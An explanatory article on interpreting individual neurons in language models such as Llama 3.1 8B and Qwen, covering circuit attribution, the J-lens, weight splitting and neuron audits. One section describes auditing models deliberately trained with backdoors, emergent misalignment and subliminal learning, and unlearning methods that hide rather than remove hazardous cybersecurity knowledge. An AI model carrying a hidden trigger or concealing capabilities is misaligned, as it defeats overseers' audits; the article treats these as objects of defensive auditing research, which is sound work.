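Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, is an ordinary dense language model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all. Meta did not train it to be interpretable. In 2026 several teams returned to its neurons and, without changing them, examined both what makes each one fire and what it adds to the model's output.

### Finding the neurons behind a verb

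Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argued that neurons had looked worse than learned features partly because of how researchers compared them. Earlier circuit studies had used an MLP layer's output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each entry of that vector is a weighted sum over all 14,336 neurons in the layer, and nothing encourages a feature to line up with a single entry. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, they found circuits about 100 times smaller.

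The main test was subject–verb agreement. The model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder versions add other nouns, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does" despite the plural "managers". For each of four versions, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it.

To rank the neurons, they estimated how much each one contributes to m, the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one:

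attribution = (activation on this sentence − activation on its partner) × ∂m/∂(activation)

The derivative is the rate at which m changes as the activation changes. In a deep network this rate can be quite different a short distance away, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several intermediate activations, which is slow and still noisy. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP:

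1. Run the model on the sentence and store every activation.
2. Replace each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on this sentence. Attention patterns and normalization divisors keep their current values. SiLU(z) is z multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, and that factor also stays fixed.
3. Wherever the model multiplies two quantities, as a gated neuron does, halve the credit that each receives.
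4. Compute all the derivatives in a single backward pass through this linear version.
5. Keep the k neurons with the highest attribution.

The halving prevents double counting. For example, a gated neuron with a gate input of 2 and an up input of 3 has an activation of 5.28. With the SiLU factor fixed at 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × gate × up. Multiplying each input by its derivative gives 5.28 for each, so together they get twice the activation. After halving, each gets 2.64, and the total credit is the same in every layer.

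The linear version serves only to rank the neurons. For the test itself, the researchers returned to the original model, fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation, and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m in the full model − m with no neurons)

Suppose the full model scores "are" 5 points above "is", and fixing all the neurons at their averages cuts this lead to 1. A circuit that restores the lead to 4.8 has a faithfulness of 3.8 / 4, or 0.95. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should leave a score near 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, and roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. These counts include a neuron twice if it appears at two positions in the sentence.

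Arora and colleagues compared the neurons with features from published sparse autoencoders for the same model. With integrated gradients, the features gave somewhat smaller circuits than the neurons did, but with RelP the difference disappeared. The autoencoder circuits could even include the reconstruction error as a component, which a circuit of neurons does not need. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion, as did a version in which the ranking method was given each sentence without its partner.

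Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly beat neurons, but their comparison removed neurons with small activations, whereas RelP ranks neurons by their estimated effect. A neuron can be very active without affecting the choice between "is" and "are".

The 200 neurons explain only that choice. Because m compares two forms of one verb, a circuit can score perfectly without explaining why the model expected a verb at all. A list of neurons also doesn't explain how they work together. When the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they needed to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

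### From Dallas to Austin

In the same paper, Arora and colleagues applied the method to the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude using learned features. To answer it, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues used the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. They kept neurons responsible for at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens, and excluded 12 neurons by hand.

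This left 257 neurons. Using descriptions from Choi and colleagues' system, the researchers picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with different units.

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggests. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

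Surprisingly, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of 50 questions about state capitals. The neuron's description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL, but their task was harder because the neuron had to produce a particular wrong answer, while here rescaling only had to disable a step.

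The 23 neurons are good evidence that some steps of this calculation use neurons with clear roles, but much weaker evidence about the other 234, because the researchers chose the 23 because of their descriptions. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

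### The J-lens

RelP measures a neuron's effect on one prompt. A description that holds across prompts has to start from something that doesn't change between them, such as the neuron's output vector. The logit lens, the comparison with token vectors described earlier, is the simplest way to read this vector, but it ignores what later layers do with the neuron's output.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds an estimate of what the later layers do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Anthropic's interpretability team, introduced it as a way to find the words that a model is inclined to say. For each layer ℓ, the team measured how a small change to the residual stream there changes the final residual stream, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

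J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and h_final is the stream after the last layer. If w is the output vector of a neuron in that layer, and leaving out normalization, its score for each token is

score = (token vector) · (J_ℓ w)

For example, a residual stream might have only two dimensions, with the token vector (1, 0) for "Paul" and (0, 1) for "John". If a neuron writes w = (1, 0), the logit lens gives "Paul" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. But if later layers usually respond to a push along the first dimension by adding twice as much along the second, J_ℓ has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). Then J_ℓ w = (1, 2), so the neuron mainly promotes "John".

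A neuron's output can have an unusual effect on one prompt, so an average over many prompts is more likely to show its general tendency. Because the lens relies on this average, it can be wrong about the neuron's effect in a particular case.

Readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model. The lens also matches directions only to single tokens, so it has no entry for a concept whose name takes several tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text add so much noise that they corrupt the average. Their improved J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each cluster, and learns a weight for each. The weighting mostly discards clusters that give poor readings.

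A larger obstacle to explaining every neuron this way is that most of what a model represents lies outside the part the lens can read, according to the paper that introduced the lens. A neuron that tracks parts of speech may have no clear effect on any word. The entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write in directions nearly perpendicular to the token vectors, so a list of promoted words would reveal almost nothing about them.

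### The neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap, working in a research programme run by Anthropic, used the J-lens to revisit why researchers had moved away from neurons. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the Instruct model, mentioned earlier, fires after both a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what makes it fire, it is as mixed as the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, but it promotes "John" on both prompts.

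To see this, one has to account for the sign of the activation when reading the output vector. Shone and Dunlap note that this neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative. For example, if the gate input is 2 and the up input is −3, the activation is −5.28. If the output vector w lowers the score of "John" by 0.5 per unit of activation, the neuron raises that score by 2.64, because the negative activation reverses the effect of w. Anyone who listed only the words that w promotes, or looked only at positive activations, would miss the name.

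"Adds 'John'" is a short, testable description, but it does not predict when the neuron will fire. Someone who knew only this description could not have guessed that a question about passwords would activate the neuron. The description may also make the neuron look simpler than it is. The evangelist and the software are different things with the same name, and a tool that reads directions as tokens cannot distinguish them. The neuron may be coherent because it is so near the output, where the model mostly needs to choose a word.

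### Three objections revisited

One objection to interpreting neurons was that most of them mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This directly challenges the objection, because if unrelated features routinely shared a neuron's output vector, activating the neuron for one of them would add the others too.

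The 1% figure counts only cases where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, but neurons can be hard to explain in other ways. Some may add nothing that anyone could name. Others may add one concept when their activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. The remaining 99% of cases therefore do not necessarily have one clear concept.

A second objection was that a model represents a concept differently from layer to layer, so someone who had learned to read one layer's neurons would have to start again at the next. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is compatible with the need for a J-lens, which exists because early and final layers use different coordinates, if most layers before the end share one set of coordinates and the last few convert it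 into token scores. A vector would then mean the same thing wherever a neuron wrote it, although the logit lens could not read it directly.

The last objection was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. The researchers agree with earlier work that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they add that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and they describe recall as following several interpretable paths, so a fact spread over many neurons can still be interpreted.

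### Neurons as detectors, steering vectors and clues

If a neuron's role is clear, researchers should be able to use it without training anything new. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) treat each neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. A neuron also adds a direction, but only when its inputs activate it. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the examples that activated them most strongly, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings.

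These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than trained classifiers in earlier tests by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Unlike the classifiers, the neurons come with the model and need no labels. Their output vectors steered the model about as well as vectors trained for that purpose.

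Shone and Dunlap also studied models that researchers had deliberately given hidden faults. Some had a backdoor, bad behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly more widely. Still others showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They found that the extra training had reused the neurons' existing functions. If that holds generally, a description written for the original model stays useful after further training, and an auditor can concentrate on the neurons that changed.

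Another study examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and analyzing the neurons helped show how they hid it.

### Splitting a neuron by its weights

Some neurons may still combine several roles, and a sample of text may not reveal every role. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weights into simpler parts without running the model.

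ROTATE takes one of the neuron's weight vectors, w, and multiplies it by the token vectors to get a score for every token. If w stands for one concept, a few related tokens should score very high or very low and the rest should score near zero. A standard measure of this pattern is kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of ((score − average score) / standard deviation)⁴

Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, and a vector scores ten words about sailing at 1 and everything else at 0. The kurtosis of its scores is 98. If the vector also scores ten words about baking at 1, the kurtosis falls to 48. A search for higher kurtosis will therefore tend to separate the sailing words from the baking words.

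A search for kurtosis alone could end up at directions that have nothing to do with the neuron. ROTATE therefore rotates w into a new vector v, and adjusts the rotation to minimise

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The second part is a penalty for moving away from w. If sailing and baking are at right angles and contribute equally, the pure sailing vector has a cosine of 0.71 with w, so the penalty is 0.29. The gain from the higher kurtosis is λ × 0.70, so the pure vector scores higher than w when λ is above about 0.42. After finding one vector, called a vocabulary channel, ROTATE hides the tokens that stand out in it and searches again, so that it doesn't keep finding the same concept. After 50 rounds, the channels together reproduce the direction of the original weights with a cosine above 0.95.

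The researchers applied this to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two of Gemma 2 2B. They had a language model describe each channel, then write 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron was reliably more active on the texts that fitted. For comparison, they broke the same weights into features from sparse autoencoders:

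| Layer | ROTATE channels that passed | Best result with autoencoder features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

Removing a channel from the weights also selectively switched off the matching part of the neuron's behaviour. Descriptions that combined all of a neuron's channels won two to three times as many direct comparisons as those from earlier methods, including Choi and colleagues' system. But between 29% and 54% of the channels failed a fairly easy test that required only a higher average activation.

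ROTATE splits a neuron into channels without using any text, but the channel descriptions depend on text. Avrahamy and colleagues gave the language model that wrote them each channel's top tokens and its strongest examples from a collection of 2 million tokens. The evidence that high kurtosis indicates a single concept is partly circular. It comes from neurons that earlier researchers had singled out for their clear effects on particular words, and the typical one had a higher kurtosis than 90 to 95% of random neurons. A neuron that does one thing unrelated to particular words could have low kurtosis.

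Each weight vector has 50 channels because the researchers chose to run 50 rounds, so the count doesn't measure how many meanings the neuron has. Several channels can cover variants of one concept, as when a larger dictionary splits a feature, so a neuron can have 50 channels and still rarely add two unrelated concepts.

### Groups of neurons that work together

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons that recur across many predictions. Unlike Arora and colleagues, they did not pick a task first. On each of 10 million prompts, they took the model's top prediction and scored every neuron at the last token by

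|activation × ∂ log(probability of the predicted token) / ∂(activation)|

The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would suggest. If one neuron appears on 100,000 of the prompts and another on 10,000, they should appear together on about 100 by chance, with a standard deviation of about ten. The researchers linked a pair only if its count was at least eight standard deviations above the expected number, which in this example means a total of about 180 prompts. An algorithm then divided the resulting network into tightly connected groups, or communities, of up to 128 neurons.

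As a check, they looked for 28 neurons in layer 18 that other researchers had found to perform base-10 addition. These neurons use waves of different periods, as in the modular addition network. The top 40 neurons by this score included 61 to 93% of those 28, depending on the task.

Each community had to pass three causal tests on new prompts. The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, and could apply the tests to any subset of the layers that the community spans:

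- **Community necessity:** setting the community's neurons to zero has to change the prediction by at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** setting all the other neurons in those layers to zero may change it by at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** setting the community and the other neurons to zero together has to change it by at least 0.7. Otherwise a community could pass the sufficiency test simply because the layers hardly mattered.

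Suppose only two next words are possible and the model gives the likelier one a 90% probability. A fall to 30% is a change of 0.79, large enough to meet the threshold for necessity. A fall to 65% is a change of 0.17, small enough to pass the sufficiency test.

One community of six neurons in six layers makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six produced a median change of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When the researchers kept the six and removed nearly all the other neurons in those layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total, the median change was 0.053.

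The six neurons seem to support mostly the same prediction, since removing any one of them barely affects it but removing several disrupts it. Other communities select "is" or "are" after "there" (9 neurons), close brackets (32 neurons) or multiply (42 neurons), and one pair of neurons makes the word "fraction" less likely.

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of 10 million new prompts. This counts a prompt as explained even if the community accounts for only one layer's contribution. The share falls to 8.7% when the community must account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least 12.

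Even on these prompts, the explanation is partial. The tests change neurons only at the last token, so attention and all earlier processing keep running. The researchers also left 17 neurons out of the communities because those neurons were among the most influential on more than a fifth of prompts. The sufficiency test still keeps any of the 17 that are in the tested layers. Setting neurons to zero instead of to their averages may make some groups look more necessary than they are.

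### Readable neurons and unexplained prompts

Most neurons may be readable even if only one prompt in ten has at least a partial explanation of this kind. Readability is judged one neuron at a time, by what triggers the neuron or what effects it has. The community tests don't check whether anyone can describe a neuron, so six neurons that nobody could describe might pass, while a thousand perfectly described ones would exceed the limit of 128.

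Most neurons in the modular addition network have a formula, but the answer depends on a sum over large groups of them, so a search for a small group that computes the answer on its own would probably find none.

Language models also use a great many neurons at once. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token if their loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each family of dense models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

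| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Many of these neurons presumably contribute very little, and a particular choice, such as between "is" and "are", depends on far fewer. But the table shows roughly how much a full account of one token would have to include, even if every neuron had a correct description.

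Redundancy can also keep a prompt out of the 10.3%. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually retains a fact until many neurons change. Suppose three separate groups of ten neurons can each lead the model to output "Austin", and all 30 neurons have accurate descriptions. Removing one group changes little because the other two remain, so none of the three passes the test of community necessity. The prompt would count as unexplained unless the algorithm put all 30 neurons in one community.

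## Qwen: an audit that finds one main job for most neurons

The strongest claim that people can interpret nearly every neuron in a language model is about Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

In the half of his October 2026 essay on language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a dense model, have one main job, allowing for small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. His 2023 project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable.

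Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, which makes 1,638,400 neurons and twice as many poles:

| Cammarata's category | Share of poles | Number of poles |
|---|---|---|
| One main job | about 90% | 2.9 million |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | 229,000 |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% | 66,000 to 131,000 |

Counting poles gives a higher share with one job than counting neurons does. A neuron that responds to ships when its activation is positive and to tax law when it is negative has two jobs, but it counts as two poles with one job each. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would have one in 81% of neurons, and the two jobs could still be unrelated. It makes sense to treat the poles separately because they push the residual stream in opposite directions, but doing so means the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7%.

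The figures come from preliminary audits. Cammarata adds that about 97% of the sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, at least in their strong activations, but these samples were relatively small. Sample size matters most for the last row of the table. If an audit of 200 poles left six unexplained, the true share could plausibly be from 1.1% to 6.4%, or 36,000 to 210,000 poles.

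He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and says that dense models and mixture-of-experts models look roughly alike. The detailed evidence published since then comes from a smaller model.

### How far down to look

In a note to the estimates, Cammarata explains that the share of neurons with one job depends on several choices, including what counts as one job. If a neuron responds to similar idioms in two languages, an auditor could count that as one job or two.

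A bigger factor is how many of a neuron's weak activations the auditor includes. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds more weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata says weak activations mostly add related things like these and seldom make a readable neuron unreadable.

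The auditor also has to choose how to set the cut-off. Suppose a neuron's highest recorded activation is 10, and its activation exceeds 5 on one token in 10,000 and 0.4 on 3% of tokens. A cut-off at half the maximum keeps only the tokens above 5, while one at the 97th percentile keeps all those above 0.4, which is 300 times as many. The auditor might find one job for the neuron with the first cut-off and four with the second.

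Cammarata is somewhat against using one standard for all neurons, and thinks researchers should trust each neuron's natural range. That may be the best way to understand a particular neuron, but if auditors can choose a different cut-off for each one, a second team is unlikely to reproduce the count.

Auditors can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. A tool reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata says that closer study of such "unrelated jobs" almost always turns up a similar explanation.

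Closer study can also bias the count if researchers re-examine only the poles labelled mixed. Suppose a tool labels 80 of 100 poles clean and 20 mixed, and researchers re-examine the 20 and find a single job for half of them. The clean share rises to 90%. If the tool also mislabelled ten of the 80, nobody will notice unless the researchers re-examine those too.

Cammarata himself does not put much weight on the 90% figure. He removed it from a draft but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number, and he warns against optimising a single "cleanliness" score. Even so, 雷峰网 reports that when Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, asked whether cleanliness could become a formal benchmark, Cammarata said it would not be hard. He suggested basing it on experiments such as controlling activations and ablating parts of the network.

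### What happens without the weak activations

A month after the essay, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published experiments of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. In each layer, a small network called a router sends the token to a few experts, which are groups of neurons. Another group, the shared expert, processes every token.

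The researchers set out in advance several ways that neurons could turn out to be a poor unit of study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups or directions were meaningful. A neuron might take extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description. Or the descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when the neuron fires and how strongly.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how much the model relies on weak activations. For each token, the chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 3,776, or 92.2%, to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

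The result shows that the model can predict text fairly well from a small part of each layer's activity at a time, which makes the activity much easier to study. This does not mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons, because the selection changes with every token, and a neuron among the weakest on one token may be among the strongest on the next.

Whether a 2.9% increase in loss is small depends on the scale used to judge it. If the original loss was 2.0, it rose to 2.058. In the earlier example, where every tenfold cut in training compute adds 0.2 to the loss, a model trained with about half the compute would have the same loss. This is far less damage than the GPT-4 dictionary did, but the comparison is loose because the researchers left the strong activations exactly as they were, so no description had to predict them.

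The weak activations could have mattered much more. Suppose each of the 320 strong neurons adds a vector of length 1 and each weak neuron adds a vector of length 0.1. If the weak vectors all pointed the same way, their sum would have length 378, more than the strong neurons' maximum of 320. If all the vectors point in random directions, they largely cancel, and the sums have lengths of about 6 for the weak neurons and 18 for the strong ones. The small rise in loss suggests that the real model is closer to the random case.

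An average rise in loss can also hide damage that falls on a few tokens. A rise of 0.058 could mean 0.058 on every token, or 0.58 on one token in ten and nothing on the rest. Multi-step reasoning is likely to suffer this kind of damage, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their work to restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which a gated neuron's gate and up inputs are both negative. This implies that removing weak activations had harmed reasoning more than one would expect from the small rise in loss.

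This kind of test ranks activations by strength, so it will tend to discard double-negative ones, whatever they do. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so when the gate is negative, the activation can be at most 0.28 times the size of the up input. The OLMo neuron that promotes "again" had its only readable behaviour in its double-negative activations.

*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) gives another reason not to dismiss inputs below zero, because, as its title indicates, they help a model tell grammatical forms apart. The paper studies a small set of neurons that give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. These neurons are hard to describe by topic, because two phrases on the same topic can produce opposite results. They may not be among the 2–4% that Cammarata could not explain, but removing them severely degrades the model, which shows that a model can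 depend heavily on a small share of its neurons.

### Grouping a neuron's uses into modes

A neuron that matters mainly when it fires strongly could still do several unrelated things. Judging this from the texts alone is partly subjective, since people can disagree about whether two texts share a concept. Tigges and colleagues therefore looked at how the model uses the neuron. For each context, they traced a "subcircuit" of the earlier neurons that drove its activation and the later neurons that used its output. They then grouped each neuron's subcircuits into clusters, or "modes".

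Suppose a neuron fires on a recipe and on a legal contract. The subjects are unrelated, but in both texts earlier neurons signal that a numbered list is under way, and later neurons use the neuron's output to predict the next number, so it has one mode. Suppose another neuron fires on "seal" in a text about the Arctic and in one about envelopes. In the Arctic text, its input comes from neurons for animals and its output promotes "pup". In the other, its input comes from neurons for stationery and its output promotes "stamp". This neuron has two modes, even though its strongest activations would all be on the same word.

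Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The rest had only a few important modes. One real example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "Tornado". The two words end in the same letters, so this may be another case of a neuron extending to something nearby, as with "iy" and "diy".

This is better evidence than a description based on top examples because it includes what the model does with the neuron's output. It can also reveal a neuron's function when the texts look unrelated, a case where the 2023 method often failed. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

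The number of modes depends on how finely the clustering divides the subcircuits, much as NeuronScope's count of meanings depended on how it grouped conditions. Coarse clusters would make almost any neuron look simple. The researchers included random directions as a control, and a low count for neurons is informative only to the extent that random directions have higher counts.

Rare modes are also easy to miss. If a mode accounts for 1% of a neuron's strong activations and researchers examine 50 of those activations, there is a 61% chance that none comes from that mode. Weighting modes by their total effect makes rare ones count for even less. That is sensible for summarising what a neuron usually does, but not for finding out whether it ever does something dangerous.

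A mode is also only a pattern of connections to other neurons. To explain it in words, researchers need to know what those neurons do, so a mistake about one can lead to mistakes about the neurons it feeds.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions by giving them to another model, the judge.

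The judge's 95% accuracy is for telling passages that activate a neuron from random text, and even a vague description can be enough for that. Suppose an agent describes the Titanic neuron as responding to "ships", and one random passage in 100 mentions a ship. The judge will be right about every Titanic passage and about 99% of the random ones, so its accuracy is 99.5% if there are equal numbers of each. But the description is much too broad. If the random passages were replaced with ones about other ships, the judge would do no better than chance.

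An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive for a neuron that seldom fires. If 100 out of 100,000 passages activate the neuron, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those and 5% of the rest, it will correctly pick out 95 passages and wrongly pick out 4,995. Fewer than 2% of the passages it picks will actually activate the neuron. Harder contrasts, such as passages that contain the right words in the wrong context, would show more about how precise the descriptions are.

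The judge also predicted strong activations token by token, and the researchers put its predictions in place of the real ones. They then measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron this repaired:

share recovered = (damage from ablation − damage with predicted activations) / (most damage that could be restored)

The result was 73%. The test is close to the ablation score from OpenAI's 2023 project.

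The denominator is the largest possible repair, which can be smaller than the total damage. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the most that predicted strong activations could restore is 0.008. Recovering 73% of that restores 0.0058, or 58% of the total. This denominator is fair to the descriptions because it excludes activations they were never meant to cover. But 73% is too high as an estimate of how much of the neuron's whole effect the description explains.

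This test also replaces one neuron at a time while the rest of the network runs normally, so later neurons can partly correct a bad prediction. If descriptions replaced all the neurons together, errors could compound from layer to layer, as they did in the attribution graphs for Claude. Replacing a whole layer would be a good intermediate test, and the rise in loss would directly measure coverage.

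The last test is the most impressive. Working from the descriptions, a model wrote text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. If a description had only picked up a coincidence in the examples, new text based on it would be unlikely to do this. But the test mainly measures the top of a neuron's range. Text packed with triggers might set a record even if the description missed half the ordinary cases. Huang and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 XL whose description, days of the week, wrongly included "Thursday". A description like that could still pass this test if the text repeated "Wednesday" many times.

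Both the prediction test and the analysis of each neuron's effect focus on strong activations, because neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%. Tigges and colleagues also say that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it, which makes strong activations the right place to start. But the other 94% of a neuron's activations fall between those limits, so on a typical token most neurons have activations that their descriptions do not cover.

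### The same test on 23 models

The sparsity result came from a single model. As reported earlier, inneratom-ai also ran the test on 23 open models (17 dense models and six mixtures of experts), counting the neurons each needs per token with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss.

One correction concerns the Qwen model. In their experiment, Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert on and didn't count its neurons. When those are included, about 18% of the active neurons were still running. The figures fit a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. But the whole shared expert didn't need to stay on. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed about 12% of them, or roughly 550 per layer. That is fewer than the 832 that had been running, but well above the 320 originally counted. The model is still sparse by this measure, though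 less so than 7.8% suggests.

Dense models need a larger share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share is 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest. Dividing the numbers of needed neurons given earlier, about 14,000 and 286,000, by these shares gives totals of about 37,000 and 1.33 million neurons. The total grows about 36-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number needed per token grows about 20-fold.

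Extra layers explain only part of this increase. The largest Gemma 3 model has 3.4 times as many layers as the smallest (62 versus 18), while the number needed in an average layer rises about sixfold, from under 800 to about 4,600. In one comparison of two IBM Granite mixture-of-experts models, however, most of the increase came from extra layers.

Setting the limit at 2.9% of each model's loss may also make the increase look somewhat steeper. A small model's loss can rise by 0.087 if it starts at 3.0, but a larger model's loss can rise by only 0.058 if it starts at 2.0. The larger model therefore has to stay closer to its original predictions in absolute terms, which takes more neurons.

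Cammarata has said that better models tend to be easier to interpret, according to 雷峰网. The new results don't contradict this if the claim is about single neurons. The larger versions of his image network had more specific neurons, which would be easier to describe. But a full account of one prediction has to cover all the neurons involved, and even if 97% of the 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model had a good description, more than 8,000 would not.

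### What the router contributes

Tigges and colleagues experimented on a mixture of experts, while the 90% estimate is for a dense model. Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) compared the two designs using sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to a few neurons for recognising a concept. They found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers. The gap widened as the router used a smaller share of the experts.

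A router can make neurons look more specialized by limiting the inputs they receive. Suppose a neuron would respond to both contracts and recipes, but the router sends only legal text to its expert. The recorded examples would show the neuron firing only on contracts, so it would look like a contract detector. In a dense layer, it would also receive recipes, and the recorded examples would include both.

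inneratom-ai tested this idea on two mixtures of experts. The neurons looked unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. The study then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar items together, and ignored the router's choices. The neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent cleanness in these models therefore came from sorting the text beforehand.

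The descriptions can still be right, because the router is part of the model and a neuron that never receives recipes never responds to them. But researchers then have to explain the router's sorting as well as the neurons. The finding may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token the model is reading. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model.

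Cammarata's audits found dense models and mixtures of experts roughly similar, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent difference between them. Both findings could be right if routing makes neurons more selective but most dense neurons already count as having one main job. Comparing the two designs under the same definition of a job would settle the question.

### Ordinary text as the easy case

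All these results also depend on the text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous author testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but objects that the choice of prompts and documents is of "paramount importance" and asks what they contained. One original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful or unexpected behaviour, and an explanation that works only on familiar text would be least reliable for that purpose.

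An average over ordinary text cannot settle this. If one document in 10,000 is an attempt to get round a model's safety training, and the descriptions are useless on all such documents, average accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. The BERT study had already shown how much a description can depend on the dataset.

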